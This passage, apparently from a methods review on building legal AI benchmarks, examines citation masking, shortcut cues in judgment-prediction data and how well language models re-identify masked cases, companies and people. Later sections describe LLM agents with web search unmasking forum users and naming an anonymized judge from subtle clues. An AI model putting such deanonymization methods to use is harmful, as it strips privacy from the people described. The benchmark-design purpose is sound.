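| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.4 | 88.7 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | 71.2 | 90.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| d1-ultra | 63.1 | 86.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 53.0 | 78.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 50.0 | 78.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 46.6 | 77.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Jev 1.14 | 45.3 | 78.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 41.7 | 73.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 41.1 | 73.4 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
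| GPT-4o mini | 34.7 | 70.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

All ten models did worse after either edit, but not by much. Replacing the citation with a fictitious one lowered scores by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, and removing it lowered them by 0.5 to 5.2 points, where half a point is about two of the 406 answers.

Demir concludes that models know much of the case law but do not depend on that knowledge. This seems right for most of the ten models but less certain for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored highest when given only the citation and lost the most when the citation was removed. The three models that scored highest with only the citation lost an average of 3.5 points when it was removed, while the other seven lost 1.8. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but we would expect this difference if memory helped a little.

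Memory doesn't explain the largest loss from fictitious citations. Mistral Small lost 5.7 points with them but only 1.5 when the citation was removed, and it identified comparatively few holdings from the citation alone. Perhaps the rewriting damaged some passages, or the invented names misled a weaker model. Adding fictitious citations also changed every case name in the passage, while removal affected only one citation.

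### Knowing a case without needing it

A model can know a cited case well and still lose little accuracy when the citation is removed, because the passage and the citation often lead to the same answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 83.5% of items right from the passage without the citation and 74.4% right from the citation alone. These figures add up to 157.9%, so it must have got at least 57.9% of the items right both ways. The small loss shows that the model can answer without the citation, but not that it ignored the citation when it was there.

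Sadhu and colleagues ran into the same limit when they replaced the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe" in 24 CaseHOLD items. Between 0% and 21.7% of answers changed, depending on the model. As they point out, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the citation or that the citation only repeated what the passage already showed.

The citation-only scores probably overstate memory somewhat. A name such as "United States v." followed by a surname suggests a criminal case, and *CommScope* reveals its answer. A model with no memory of the cases would therefore score above 20%. Asking the same question about cases decided after the model's knowledge cutoff would show how much it can score without memory.

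A model may also know a precedent's holding when it sees the citation, even if it cannot produce the citation itself. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to supply authorities from memory. On the tasks that relied most on retrieval, 20 of them gave specific but wrong or barely relevant authorities more than 94% of the time.

### What CaseHOLD cannot tell a constitutional test maker

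CaseHOLD tests whether a model can identify what a cited case held, whereas a constitutional test requires the model to decide the case itself. A model that recognizes *Tinker* from the armbands can recall the result without any citation, and neither Arvin nor Demir measured this kind of recall.

The losses may also be small because CaseHOLD supplies material that a constitutional item leaves out. Its passages usually contain some of the citing court's reasoning, and its five options state possible rules in words. A constitutional item normally withholds the reasoning and may offer only "yes" or "no", so one citation may be the model's only information about the relevant law. Removing it could lower the score by far more than five points, and the test maker might wrongly attribute the drop to the model no longer being able to recall the case.

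The losses also concern the names of precedents, not the provision at issue. When Sadhu and colleagues changed the treaty article or area of law in a question, between 30.0% and 76.7% of answers changed. Some of these answers should change, because a different article makes it a different question. Masking a provision such as "the First Amendment" also changes the question being tested.

Other citations in the passage can help identify the missing one. For *CLERC* (2024), Hou, Weller and colleagues took 300-word passages from US federal opinions, removed the citation in the middle, and used keyword search to look for the cited case among 1.84 million documents. The case appeared in the first 1,000 results for 48.3% of passages when the other citations remained and for 43.9% when those were removed too. Keyword search doesn't draw on memorised cases, so the difference comes from the other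 citations. Demir left the other citations in place when removing the cited one, which may partly explain why removal had so little effect.

### Checking the rewritten passages

Demir discarded 94 rewrites, nearly a fifth of the sample, and they may not be typical. Replacing all the case names changes a passage more when it has many, so such passages are more likely to fail a check on how much the text changed. Models may also recognize these passages easily. A test maker would do better to repair them by hand than to drop them, since the remaining items could make the drawbacks of masking look smaller than they are.

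A rewrite can pass an automated similarity check and still be wrong, because dropping a "not" barely changes the score. When Verma used a language model to alter single citations, it often changed the text of other citations or introduced unrelated defects, so the study used fixed rules instead. Fixed rules are also imperfect. Hou and colleagues checked 1,000 sentences by hand and found that their program had correctly identified and removed 87.8% of the citation sentences.

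The two methods can be combined. A program finds the citations, a person checks the list and writes the replacements, and a second program compares the old and new texts character by character. Any difference outside a listed citation is an error. Someone with legal training still has to read the result, because the comparison does not test whether a replacement states the rule fairly.

### How the COLIEE competitions suppress citations

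The Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment (COLIEE) has hidden citations on a large scale for years. In one of its tasks, the organizers replace each reference to an earlier case in a Canadian judgment with the fixed marker "fragment suppressed", and a search system has to find the cited cases. *Statute-enhanced lexical retrieval of court cases for COLIEE 2022* (2023) describes the same practice in an earlier round.

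The suppression is not always complete. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), by the team that won this year's round, describes the judgments as having all citations redacted. But Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1*, reproduce a passage in which the marker hides only the case name. It leaves "2005 FCA 404", which gives the year, court and number of the ruling, and a reference to a printed law report. Either would let a model look up the case. Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, counted 314 suppressed fragments for every full citation that survived in the 2026 test files. That ratio is good, but a count of full citations can miss partly suppressed ones like this. A test maker who borrows the method should search for leftover numbers as well as names.

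The text around a citation also reveals a lot. In the 2026 competition on finding cited cases, the winning system found 42% of them, and 42% of its suggestions were correct. Cho and colleagues used simple pattern rules to extract judges' names, statute numbers and even the outcome, "dismissed" or "allowed", from the suppressed judgments. Leaving these details in is acceptable when the task is to find cited cases, but in a constitutional test the outcome is the answer the model is supposed to work out.

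Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024) object to the whole approach in *ECtHR-PCR*. They argue that search systems learn to use the markers and the text just before them, which a judge sometimes copied word for word from the cited case. The judgment also still contains the court's reasoning, which nobody has before the ruling. Their data set, built from European human rights judgments, gives the system only the facts. Someone building a test from constitutional cases can do the same and avoid the markers, but then has to write out the controlling rule, because the facts section may not contain it.

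## What masking did to scores in judgment prediction studies

Before language models had learned enough case law to answer from memory, researchers were already masking court cases because they were concerned about bias. A program trained to predict rulings might learn that complaints from a certain city usually succeed, and then rely on the city's name instead of on what happened in the case.

### Masking names and places

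Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, looked for this bias in about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained several classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts, on 7,100 of the cases. They then used them to predict, from the facts of 2,998 later cases, whether the Court had found a violation. In a case about police officers who beat a man for hours, one classifier gave weight to his bruises and concussion, but also to the name of the city, Kharkiv. To find out how much such names mattered, the researchers replaced every name their software recognized with a label for its type, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION", and trained and tested the classifiers again.

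Masking barely changed the scores, which are macro-F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 gives each outcome equal weight, so a program cannot do well by always choosing the more common one. The best classifier, a version of the language model BERT adapted to long documents, scored 82.0 before masking and 80.1 after. The scores of two other neural networks fell from 80.5 to 80.2 and from 79.5 to 78.9, and that of a simpler program that counted words and phrases fell from 71.8 to 70.9. Scores for the same network varied between training runs, in some cases by more than two points, so only BERT's drop stands out, and only slightly.

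This result is weak evidence about memory. The classifiers had learned from other cases, not the one they were predicting, so a name could help them only by linking the case to how similar disputes from the same place had ended. A current model may have been trained on the judgment itself, in which case a name could raise its score by far more than two points.

Another difference is that Chalkidis and colleagues retrained their classifiers on masked text, which let the classifiers adjust to it. A test maker today gives masked text to a model that learned from unmasked text.

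In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik (2021) also masked names in a large collection of Indian Supreme Court judgments used to train prediction programs. This was again a precaution against bias in classifiers, so it has the same limits as evidence about memory. The more useful finding is that the passages behind the program's predictions differed significantly from the explanations legal experts gave, so a program can predict a ruling correctly from text that a lawyer would consider irrelevant.

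In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues left place names in, arguing that some countries are notorious for violating particular rights and that the judges know which country they are dealing with. That is a good reason to keep the names when forecasting rulings, but it is a reason to mask them in a constitutional test, because a government's poor record does not show that it broke the law this time.

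### Other clues can replace the names

The European data contained stronger clues than names. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found them with help from an expert on the Court. About 2,600 of the 7,100 training cases were applications that the Court had rejected as inadmissible, for example because they arrived late. The data set labelled these as "no violation", although the Court had never examined whether a violation had occurred.

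Nearly all of the inadmissible cases opened with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases, the Court puts this information in a separate section, which the data set leaves out, so their paragraph numbers start higher. A classifier could therefore recognize many of the "no violation" cases by their layout. When Santosh and colleagues inserted the single word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, trained classifiers changed their prediction.

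A classifier trained on text with the paragraph numbers scored 81.2 on similar text, but 51.2 when the researchers removed only the numbers from the test cases. The drop suggests that it had learned almost nothing else. A classifier trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so the rest of the text contained enough information for a similar score. The loss from masking therefore depends heavily on whether a program was trained on masked text.

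These clues may also help explain why masking names lowered scores so little in the study by Chalkidis and colleagues. They used the same data, and a classifier can still use the layout when the name of a city is masked.

Santosh and colleagues then tried to stop a classifier from using the country, the length of the text and a list of telltale words. They trained it to predict the outcome while making it hard for a second program to work out any of these details from the classifier's internal representation of the case. The classifier scored 81.5, almost the same as the original 81.2.

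The text behind the predictions did change. The researchers took the paragraphs that most influenced each classifier and checked how many the expert had marked as relevant. The share was 29.7% for the original classifier, barely above the 28.2% expected from choosing paragraphs at random, and 34.5% for the retrained one. The sample was small and even the higher figure is low, but the comparison is a reason not to judge a masked test by its score alone. A score can stay the same after masking because the model never used the masked details, or because it switched to other clues that are just as irrelevant.

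### Wording that reveals the result

A more common giveaway than layout is an outcome cue in the account of the facts, such as a remark that the tribunal did not believe the employee. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such cues in rulings of the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. One ruling often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so the researchers split 13,253 rulings into 33,158 claims and had programs predict whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way.

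The programs read a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 words long, rather than the ruling itself. A language model had written the summaries for an earlier project, with instructions to leave out the outcome. Even so, when two annotators trained in employment law reviewed the 1,128 test claims, at least one of them marked 289 (25.6%) as containing wording that gave away the result. A test maker who has a language model summarize the facts should expect some summaries to reveal the outcome, however clear the instructions are.

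The best classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek identify the ones that seemed to reveal the result, which came to 200, including "claimant failed to". They then trained and tested the classifier with and without those phrases.

| Text used in training | Text used in the test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | All phrases | 62.3 |
| All phrases | Telltale phrases masked | 60.9 |
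| Telltale phrases masked | Telltale phrases masked | 61.6 |
| Telltale phrases only | Telltale phrases only | 56.1 |

Given only the 200 phrases, the classifier beat human experts, who scored about 51 after reading the full summaries. Always answering "loss" would have scored about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection. Yet masking the phrases before training lowered the score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that classifiers use shortcuts when these are available but otherwise find genuine legal information.

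The evidence for shortcuts is stronger than the evidence for genuine legal information, because the list of phrases is unreliable. A law professor and a doctoral student judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. DeepSeek probably missed some cues that the retrained classifier could have used.

The list also includes phrases that may be harmless. "Unauthorised deduction from" is presumably the start of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a common type of claim. If such claims often succeed, the phrase can help a classifier predict the outcome without giving it away. The score of 56.1 therefore partly reflects which kinds of claim tend to win.

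DeepSeek also made its own predictions from the same summaries, which is closer to how researchers test language models today. It scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. Watson and colleagues warn that it may have seen some of the rulings in training. If so, remembering them didn't help it much, though these are ordinary employment disputes, not famous cases.

### When the answer is printed in the document

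Sometimes the text contains the answer word for word. *Multi-Legal-Bench* measured how often this happens in tests built from official court records in France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Courts publish details such as the type of court or the form of the decision alongside each document, and these details make convenient answer keys. But a decision normally states which court issued it and what form it takes.

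To find out how much this matters, the study used its keyword scan, which doesn't use a model. The scan searches the first 1,500 characters of a document for the possible answers and returns the longest one it finds, or the most common answer if it finds none. It scored 96% on distinguishing Dutch judgments from advisory opinions, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer. On identifying the type of a French court, it scored 84%, compared with 33%.

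A scan shows that the answer is available, but not that a model uses it. The study therefore masked the answer words in the six tasks where the scan had done better than always guessing the most common answer, then retested nine models on the same documents. Eight of them lost accuracy in most of the six tasks. In the Dutch task, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33 points. Claude Sonnet 5 was hardly affected, staying within one point of its original accuracy in five tasks and losing 4.2 points in the sixth.

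Some of the losses came from the format of Haiku's answers. Without the answer word in the text, Haiku more often replied with a paragraph, and the scoring program read only the first line. This explains part of its losses in the Czech and Lithuanian tasks, but not its 33-point loss in the Dutch task, where nearly all of its answers were still a single word.

Before drawing any conclusions, the study reran the keyword scan on the masked documents. In all six tasks, the scan now did about as well as always choosing the most common answer, or worse. This check matters because masking often misses inflected forms. The Polish word for a judgment, for example, changes its ending with its role in the sentence. If the scan had still done better than always choosing the most common answer, some answer words would have remained, and the models' scores on the masked text would have meant little.

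Masked documents can pass the check and still reveal the answer, because the scan searches only for the answer words. In the Dutch task, all the advisory opinions come from the office of the Procurator General at the Dutch supreme court, and the masking left the office's name in place. A model that associates this name with advisory opinions can answer correctly without examining the form of the document. Accuracy after masking is therefore an upper bound on legal understanding, because it includes whatever the model gained from clues left unmasked.

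A model that scores no higher than a word-search scan may still be doing more than searching for words. In a Polish task, the scan got 66.5% before masking and the models did only slightly better. After masking, the scan fell to 33%, but the models still got between 57% and 71%.

Leaked answers can also hide differences between models. In the Dutch task, the best and worst models were less than one point apart before masking and almost 48 points apart afterwards. A test maker who tries a new test on only one strong model could easily conclude that the test's leaks are harmless.

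However, masking sometimes affects stronger models more. When Deußer and colleagues anonymized texts for a range of general tasks, the more capable models' scores fell the most, perhaps because those models made more use of the details that were removed. The results probably differ because the studies masked different things. A strong model can still work out the answer when a word that merely repeats it is masked, but not when a fact it needs is masked.

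Only one task in *Multi-Legal-Bench* resembles a constitutional test. It gives a model the facts of a French case, with the ruling removed, and asks for the outcome. The scan had nothing to find in this task and scored 32%, the same as always choosing the most common outcome. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 44%. But most of these cases come from France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. That court reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not reopen the facts, so the facts alone leave out much of what it was deciding.

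### Facts written after the decision

Even after a test maker removes every telltale phrase, a more basic problem remains because the court already knew the result when it wrote the facts. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that the facts in a judgment are not simply what the parties knew beforehand. The two sides usually disagree about what happened, witnesses change their accounts, and the court decides whom to believe. It then reports the facts that matter under the rules it has chosen to apply. Of the 171 prediction studies they reviewed, only 12 used information that was available before the ruling.

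*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) proposes separate names for tasks that researchers had all called prediction. "Outcome identification" means finding the verdict in a text that states it. "Outcome-based judgement categorisation" means sorting finished judgments by result, using the parts that don't state the result. Only work with material from before the ruling counts as "forecasting".

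Medvedeva and colleagues measured the difference on European human rights cases. When an application deserves closer examination, the Court often sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with questions about it. It publishes these summaries, many of them years before it rules. The researchers trained and tested classifiers on the same cases, using either the facts from the final judgment or the earlier summary. The table shows macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a classifier based on BERT.

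| Year of the rulings in the test | Facts from the final judgment | Summary from before the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

In four of the five years, the classifier did much better with facts written after the decision. The exception was 2020, when its score on the final judgments fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a reason in the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the countries involved, but found none.

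The final judgments were slightly longer than the summaries, at about 2,000 words compared with 1,800. To check whether length mattered, the researchers trimmed the judgments to the length of the summaries and tested a simpler classifier, which did about as well as before. They concluded that a case's outcome affects how the Court words the facts. The simpler classifier also relied on longer phrases in the final judgments than in the summaries, which would be consistent with it relying on the Court's standard formulas.

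Hindsight probably explains only part of the gap. The earlier summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also gives the government's, so a classifier working from the summary lacks information the judges had. Medvedeva and colleagues also counted some inadmissible applications as "no violation". If those texts had the distinctive layout that Santosh and colleagues found a year later, it would also have inflated the scores on final judgments.

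Medvedeva and McBride object mainly to claims that a program can forecast rulings for lawyers and their clients, and a constitutional test involves no such claim. In the test, a model applies the law to a given set of facts, which may include findings the court made after hearing the evidence. The objection matters when the court's selection of facts makes its own result look obvious, because the model can then answer correctly by following the tone of the court's account.

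*Tinker*, the armband case, shows how much the selection can matter. Justice Abe Fortas, writing for the majority, reported a few hostile remarks outside the classrooms but no threats or violence at school. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, added that arguments with one of the pupils had practically wrecked a mathematics lesson. The case depended on whether the armbands disrupted the school, so an item based only on the majority's account is easier than the question the justices faced.

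### Preparing the facts

The simplest precaution is to cut the order and the court's reasoning, but this is easy to get wrong. Medvedeva and colleagues note that an influential early study of European cases accidentally left in arguments that referred to the outcome, which inflated its scores. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) used software to label each sentence of the Indian judgments by its function, then gave models the facts along with the statutes and precedents. For a test with a few hundred items, a person can label the sentences by hand and will better handle those that mix facts and reasoning. In "The principal banned the armbands out of an unfounded fear of disorder," for example, the ban is a fact the item needs, but "unfounded" is a judgment it should leave out.

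Screening the remaining facts is harder because the sentence that reveals the result may also matter most in law. The item has to state whether the armbands disrupted lessons, but it can leave out the court's evaluative wording, such as "unfounded", "merely" or "failed to show". A dissent is useful because its author had a reason to mention the facts that the majority left out.

The test maker can avoid much of the problem by writing the facts from documents that predate the ruling, if they are available. The European Court's summaries are almost finished test items because they contain a story and a legal question but no answer, though the test maker would have to add the government's side. For US Supreme Court cases, the parties' briefs are public and present both sides. The lower court's opinion also predates the ruling, but its author was justifying a result too, and the Supreme Court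 may have reversed it.

Software can help find cues that a reader would overlook. Santosh and colleagues trained simple decision trees to predict the outcome from individual words, removed the words the trees used, and repeated the process. Their expert then sorted the words into those with legal meaning and those without. The method takes thousands of cases, so someone making a small test would have to build the word list from other rulings of the same court and then search the test items for those words.

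Finally, a test maker should report how well one can score without any legal reasoning. *Multi-Legal-Bench* recommends reporting, for every task, the scores from always choosing the most common answer, from a keyword scan, and from several models of different strengths on masked text. For a constitutional test, the scan would search for words such as "unconstitutional", "upheld" and "violated". Santosh and colleagues also suggest trying to predict outcomes from the length of the text and from single words.

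Scores on a small test vary by chance. If 120 of 200 items have the answer "violation", always answering "violation" scores 60%. A method with the same underlying accuracy would often score three or four points higher or lower, so a scan's score of 63% could easily be due to chance. A scan that scores 75% has almost certainly found wording that helps predict the answer, and the test maker should check which words it matched before testing a model on the items.

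## Recognizing a case from its facts alone

A test maker can remove the names, dates, citations and telltale phrases from a case, but must keep the facts of the dispute because a model needs them to judge it. Those facts alone may be enough to identify the case. Anyone who has studied American constitutional law will think of *Tinker* on reading that a school suspended pupils for wearing black armbands.

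Nobody seems to have published how often language models recognize masked constitutional cases. The closest measurements come from Swiss court rulings, Wikipedia biographies, company presentations and the profiles of internet users. Recognition rates range from almost zero to 100% and seem to depend mainly on how famous the subject is, how much text the model reads and whether it can search the web.

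### How ordinary details combine

Imagine a country whose courts have published 30,000 constitutional decisions. A test maker turns one of them into this masked item:

> A retired man who lived in a seaside town criticized the town council in public. The town fined him. Did the fine violate his freedom of speech?

No single detail gives the case away. The table uses invented shares to work out how many decisions still fit after each detail.

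| Detail | Share of all decisions that fit | Decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute is about free speech | 1 in 10 | 3,000 |
| The other side is a town | 1 in 5 | 600 |
| The penalty was a fine | 1 in 6 | 100 |
| The person was retired | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| It happened by the sea | 1 in 5 | 1 |

The calculation is 30,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1. Even the rarest detail, the man's retirement, matches 1,500 decisions by itself, but all five details together match about one decision.

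When the result is 1, more than one decision may still match. The real case always fits its own description, so the 1 is the average number of other decisions that fit by coincidence. The chance that no other decision fits is about 37%. A sixth detail that fits 1 decision in 20 would raise that chance to about 95%.

A few facts can also be enough to identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender together could single out 87% of the US population.

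Multiplying the shares is correct only if the details are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help you guess the others. Details are often linked. Towns mostly punish people with fines, so perhaps half of the decisions involving a town concern a fine, rather than a sixth. Retired people like to live by the sea, so they might appear in 1 in 10 seaside cases rather than 1 in 20. With these figures, the description fits six decisions instead of one.

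A case can also be easier to identify when its details rarely occur together. Suppose that schoolchildren appear in 1 decision in 40 and campaign spending in 1 in 40. If the two were independent, about 19 decisions would include both. But schoolchildren are rarely involved in disputes over campaign spending, so there may be only one such decision, and two fairly common details would then be enough to find it. A test maker should therefore look for unusual combinations of facts as well as unusual facts.

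In the seaside example, the man's retirement and the sea don't matter legally. If both are removed, about 100 decisions fit the remaining facts. The other three details have to stay, because without them there is no legal question, so even careful editing cannot hide the case in a larger group.

Still, a model can only recognize cases it learned about in training, rather than check a description against a complete list of decisions. It may also have learned one case so much better than the others that it names that one even when several fit the description.

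### Swiss rulings

In 2023, Nyffenegger and colleagues asked language models to name the masked person in 7,673 decisions that the Swiss Federal Supreme Court had published in 2019 with the names hidden. The court checked the plausible guesses, since nobody else knew the answers. The models identified only one person, and the two that found the name were small models trained on legal text.

That result is now mainly of historical interest, and it never cleanly measured what models could recognize. The study tested GPT-4, its strongest model, on only 50 of the rulings, chosen because other models had made their most plausible guesses on them. GPT-4's most common answer was "I don't know", although it had been told to guess. Nyffenegger and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it to avoid making things up or to protect people's privacy. The low figure therefore reflects a mix of inability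 and refusal that cannot be separated afterwards.

The Swiss study's question was also harder than the one that matters for a masked test. The published rulings omit the names, so a model could have learned a ruling thoroughly, including who won, and still not know who the person was. The study counted that as a failure, but someone building a test from constitutional cases would count it as recognition.

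A smaller experiment in the same study shows that the masked rulings contained enough information to identify people. The researchers linked seven rulings by hand to newspaper coverage of the same events. They collected roughly 100 articles per ruling because each article mentioned different things about the person, and one alone was not enough to identify anyone. Given only the rulings, the models named none of the seven people correctly.

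The researchers then mixed the articles with 1,000 unrelated ones and had a search program pick out the passages most similar to a summary of each ruling. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people from the summaries and passages, and GPT-3.5 identified four, though each produced only one full name. Both models missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify. Seven hand-picked rulings are too few to estimate a rate, but the results are strong evidence that the court's masking left identifying clues.

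### Famous people in Wikipedia

Nyffenegger and colleagues also tested the models on 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, because the Swiss rulings had no answer key. They chose long articles, assuming these described better-known people. Software paraphrased each article sentence by sentence and masked the person's name, and the models received the first 1,000 characters. GPT-4 scored 0.71 out of 1 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.52.

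The scoring was generous because it counted a biography as identified if any of up to five guesses shared any part of the person's name. "Max Orwell" would have been correct for George Orwell. GPT-4 got 0.65 on a stricter score that gives more weight to last names. The biographies were also easier to identify than a well-masked test item, because they kept everything except the name. One, for example, still described its subject as the 16th president of the United States, assassinated in 1865.

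Even so, the contrast with the Swiss rulings is large, and fame probably explains much of it. The training data contains many texts that connect a well-known person's name with the facts of their life, but it may contain none that connect a Swiss litigant's name with the facts of a ruling.

The biographies also gave the researchers enough data to study what helps a model recognize its subject:

- **Model size.** Larger versions of the same model usually did better, although on average the gains slowed after about 3 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.
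- **Text length.** Scores rose steeply until the model had about 2,000 characters to read, or roughly 350 words, and then levelled off for most models.
- **Training to follow instructions.** Models with this training did much better than versions without it that had learned from the same texts. The untrained versions had the knowledge but often did not produce a name.
- **Paraphrase.** Rewording the articles made little difference. The average score of five of the better models fell from 0.35 to 0.33 when the original and the paraphrase were equally long.

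When the researchers compared eight original sentences with eight paraphrased ones, the average fell a little more, from 0.33 to 0.28. But the paraphrased sentences were about a third shorter, so some of that drop may come from missing facts.

The results on length and paraphrase are the most useful for preparing test items. Many constitutional items are shorter than 350 words, and in that range every extra sentence helped the models recognize the case. Cutting a 300-word item to 100 words may therefore make the case noticeably harder to recognize, while cutting 3,000 words to 1,000 may change very little. Rewording the court's account is worth doing to remove cues to the outcome, but it will not hide the case if the facts stay the same.

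All these figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. Lermen and colleagues still cited the Swiss study in February 2026 for its finding that even the best models struggled with anonymized legal documents. A test maker can't assume the same of a current model, especially one more willing to guess.

### Masked companies

Finance researchers have a similar problem when they test whether a model can predict share prices from old company news, because the model may have memorized what happened next. Some therefore mask the company's identity, and *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tests whether that works.

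The researchers used earnings calls, in which a company's managers present recent results to investors. A language model removed the names, numbers, places and dates from the chief executive's opening statement, and GPT-4o then tried to name the company. The researchers repeated the test with masked news headlines, first giving GPT-4o at least ten headlines about one company from the same month, then one headline at a time. All the texts in the table date from before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff.

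| Masked text | Companies | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's statement | Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100% |
| Chief executive's statement | Large companies | 66% |
| Chief executive's statement | Medium-sized companies | 41% |
| Chief executive's statement | Small companies | 31% |
| A month of headlines | Seven leading technology companies | 70% |
| One headline | Largest tenth of companies | 8% |

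The model recognized well-known companies more often than obscure ones, and long texts more often than short ones, as it did with the Wikipedia biographies. The rate for small companies was still surprisingly high. In one example, GPT-4o correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. The masked text mentioned production delays, design centres, a large order and a change in tax law, none of which would identify a company by itself.

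GPT-4o scored 8% on single headlines. Random guessing would have scored 1.4%, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7%, so GPT-4o may have done little more than favour famous names.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried more drastic masking. GPT-4o rewrote each headline as one sentence about its likely economic effect, and a second model masked that sentence. The headline "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico", for instance, became a statement that the firm could earn more by reaching new customers in an unnamed place. When GPT-4o then had to name the company from the masked sentence, it was right for 46% of the sentences about Apple, 22% of those about Microsoft and less than 1% of those about Nvidia.

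The model seems to have reached the higher rates by inferring the company from the type of news, or by guessing Apple often, without remembering the event. In Lopez-Lira and colleagues' control data, which covers headlines published after the knowledge cutoff that the model cannot have learned, it still named Apple correctly 39% of the time, and its rates for Microsoft and Amazon were slightly higher than before the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instead treat the higher rates as a sign that the model can still connect the rewritten text with what it remembers.

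This difference matters when applying the finance results to court cases. A company appears in thousands of headlines, so identifying it does not reveal what its shares did on a particular day. But a case name usually belongs to one dispute with one result, so a model that correctly names a famous case has probably learned how it ended.

The same kind of rewriting would reduce *Tinker* to a sentence such as "A public institution punished people for peacefully expressing an opinion." That hides both the armbands and the school. The rule in *Tinker* depends on whether the pupils' speech threatened to disrupt the school, so a model could no longer apply it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the same trade-off. "A company reported weak demand" is too vague to support a forecast, but a description of a smartphone maker with weak Chinese demand at the end of 2018 can only refer to Apple.

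Masking seems to work much better when the material contains no story. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tests AI agents on stock trading and replaces each share's name with a code and each date with a day number. Ten attackers tried to undo the masking, using clues such as the industry and how sharply the price moved. They recovered the share and date together at most 1.5% of the time, though they may have recovered the share alone more often. A constitutional item cannot consist only of codes and numbers, because the model has to read what the government did to someone.

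### Identification with web search

A model with web search can identify a case without remembering it. Lermen and colleagues measured how much web search helps to identify internet users. They took 338 people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized what each person had written, removing names, usernames and links but keeping details such as employers and interests. An AI agent then searched the web for the person.

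The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that these people were easier to find than most because they had never tried to hide who they were. A landmark case may also be easier to identify than most.

Two further experiments without web search help explain why the agent did so well. In one, a system built from language models tried to match people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialized ones, using only the films they mentioned. It answered only when it was confident enough for 90% of its matches to be right. As in the seaside example, people were easier to identify when they had revealed more details. The system found 3.1% of those who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned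 at least ten.

In the other experiment, a similar system matched LinkedIn profiles with Hacker News accounts. When the number of accounts to choose from grew from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people it found fell only from 68% to 55%. A model may therefore recognize a masked case even if the country has published tens of thousands of cases.

The Judicial Conference's *In re Judicial Complaint* (2026), a decision on judicial misconduct, refers to a federal judge only as "the subject judge", but it states that the case came from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Above the Law's *Judiciary Tried To Hide ‘Sex In Chambers’ Judge’s Name* (2026) reports that the legal news site gave this decision and the circuit's own report to two AI models with web search, and both named the same judge within about ten minutes. Bloomberg Law later confirmed the name with a source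 familiar with the investigation.

The reports left out the judge's name, district and gender. The clues that remained were ordinary:

- The judge hired law clerks for staggered two-year terms, which most judges do not.
- The reports mentioned a "District Attorney". Florida's local prosecutors have a different title, so the models ruled out the whole state.
- The judge's punishment included never becoming chief judge, which meant that the judge was neither the current chief nor semi-retired.
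- Investigators had interviewed clerks who worked for the judge as early as 2020, which ruled out anyone appointed later.

The models also used information from outside the reports. According to the reports, no cases involving a certain police department had come before the judge, and the AI search compared this with the court records of the remaining candidates.

This example does not indicate how often the method works, because it is a single success and a news site has little reason to write about failed attempts. It shows that a harmless-looking term can narrow the possibilities. "District Attorney" is the title of an office, and a constitutional item usually has to keep such titles.

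Anyone running a masked test should switch off web search and any other tool that can reach case law or news. With search, a model may easily find even an obscure case and read the ruling without having to remember it.

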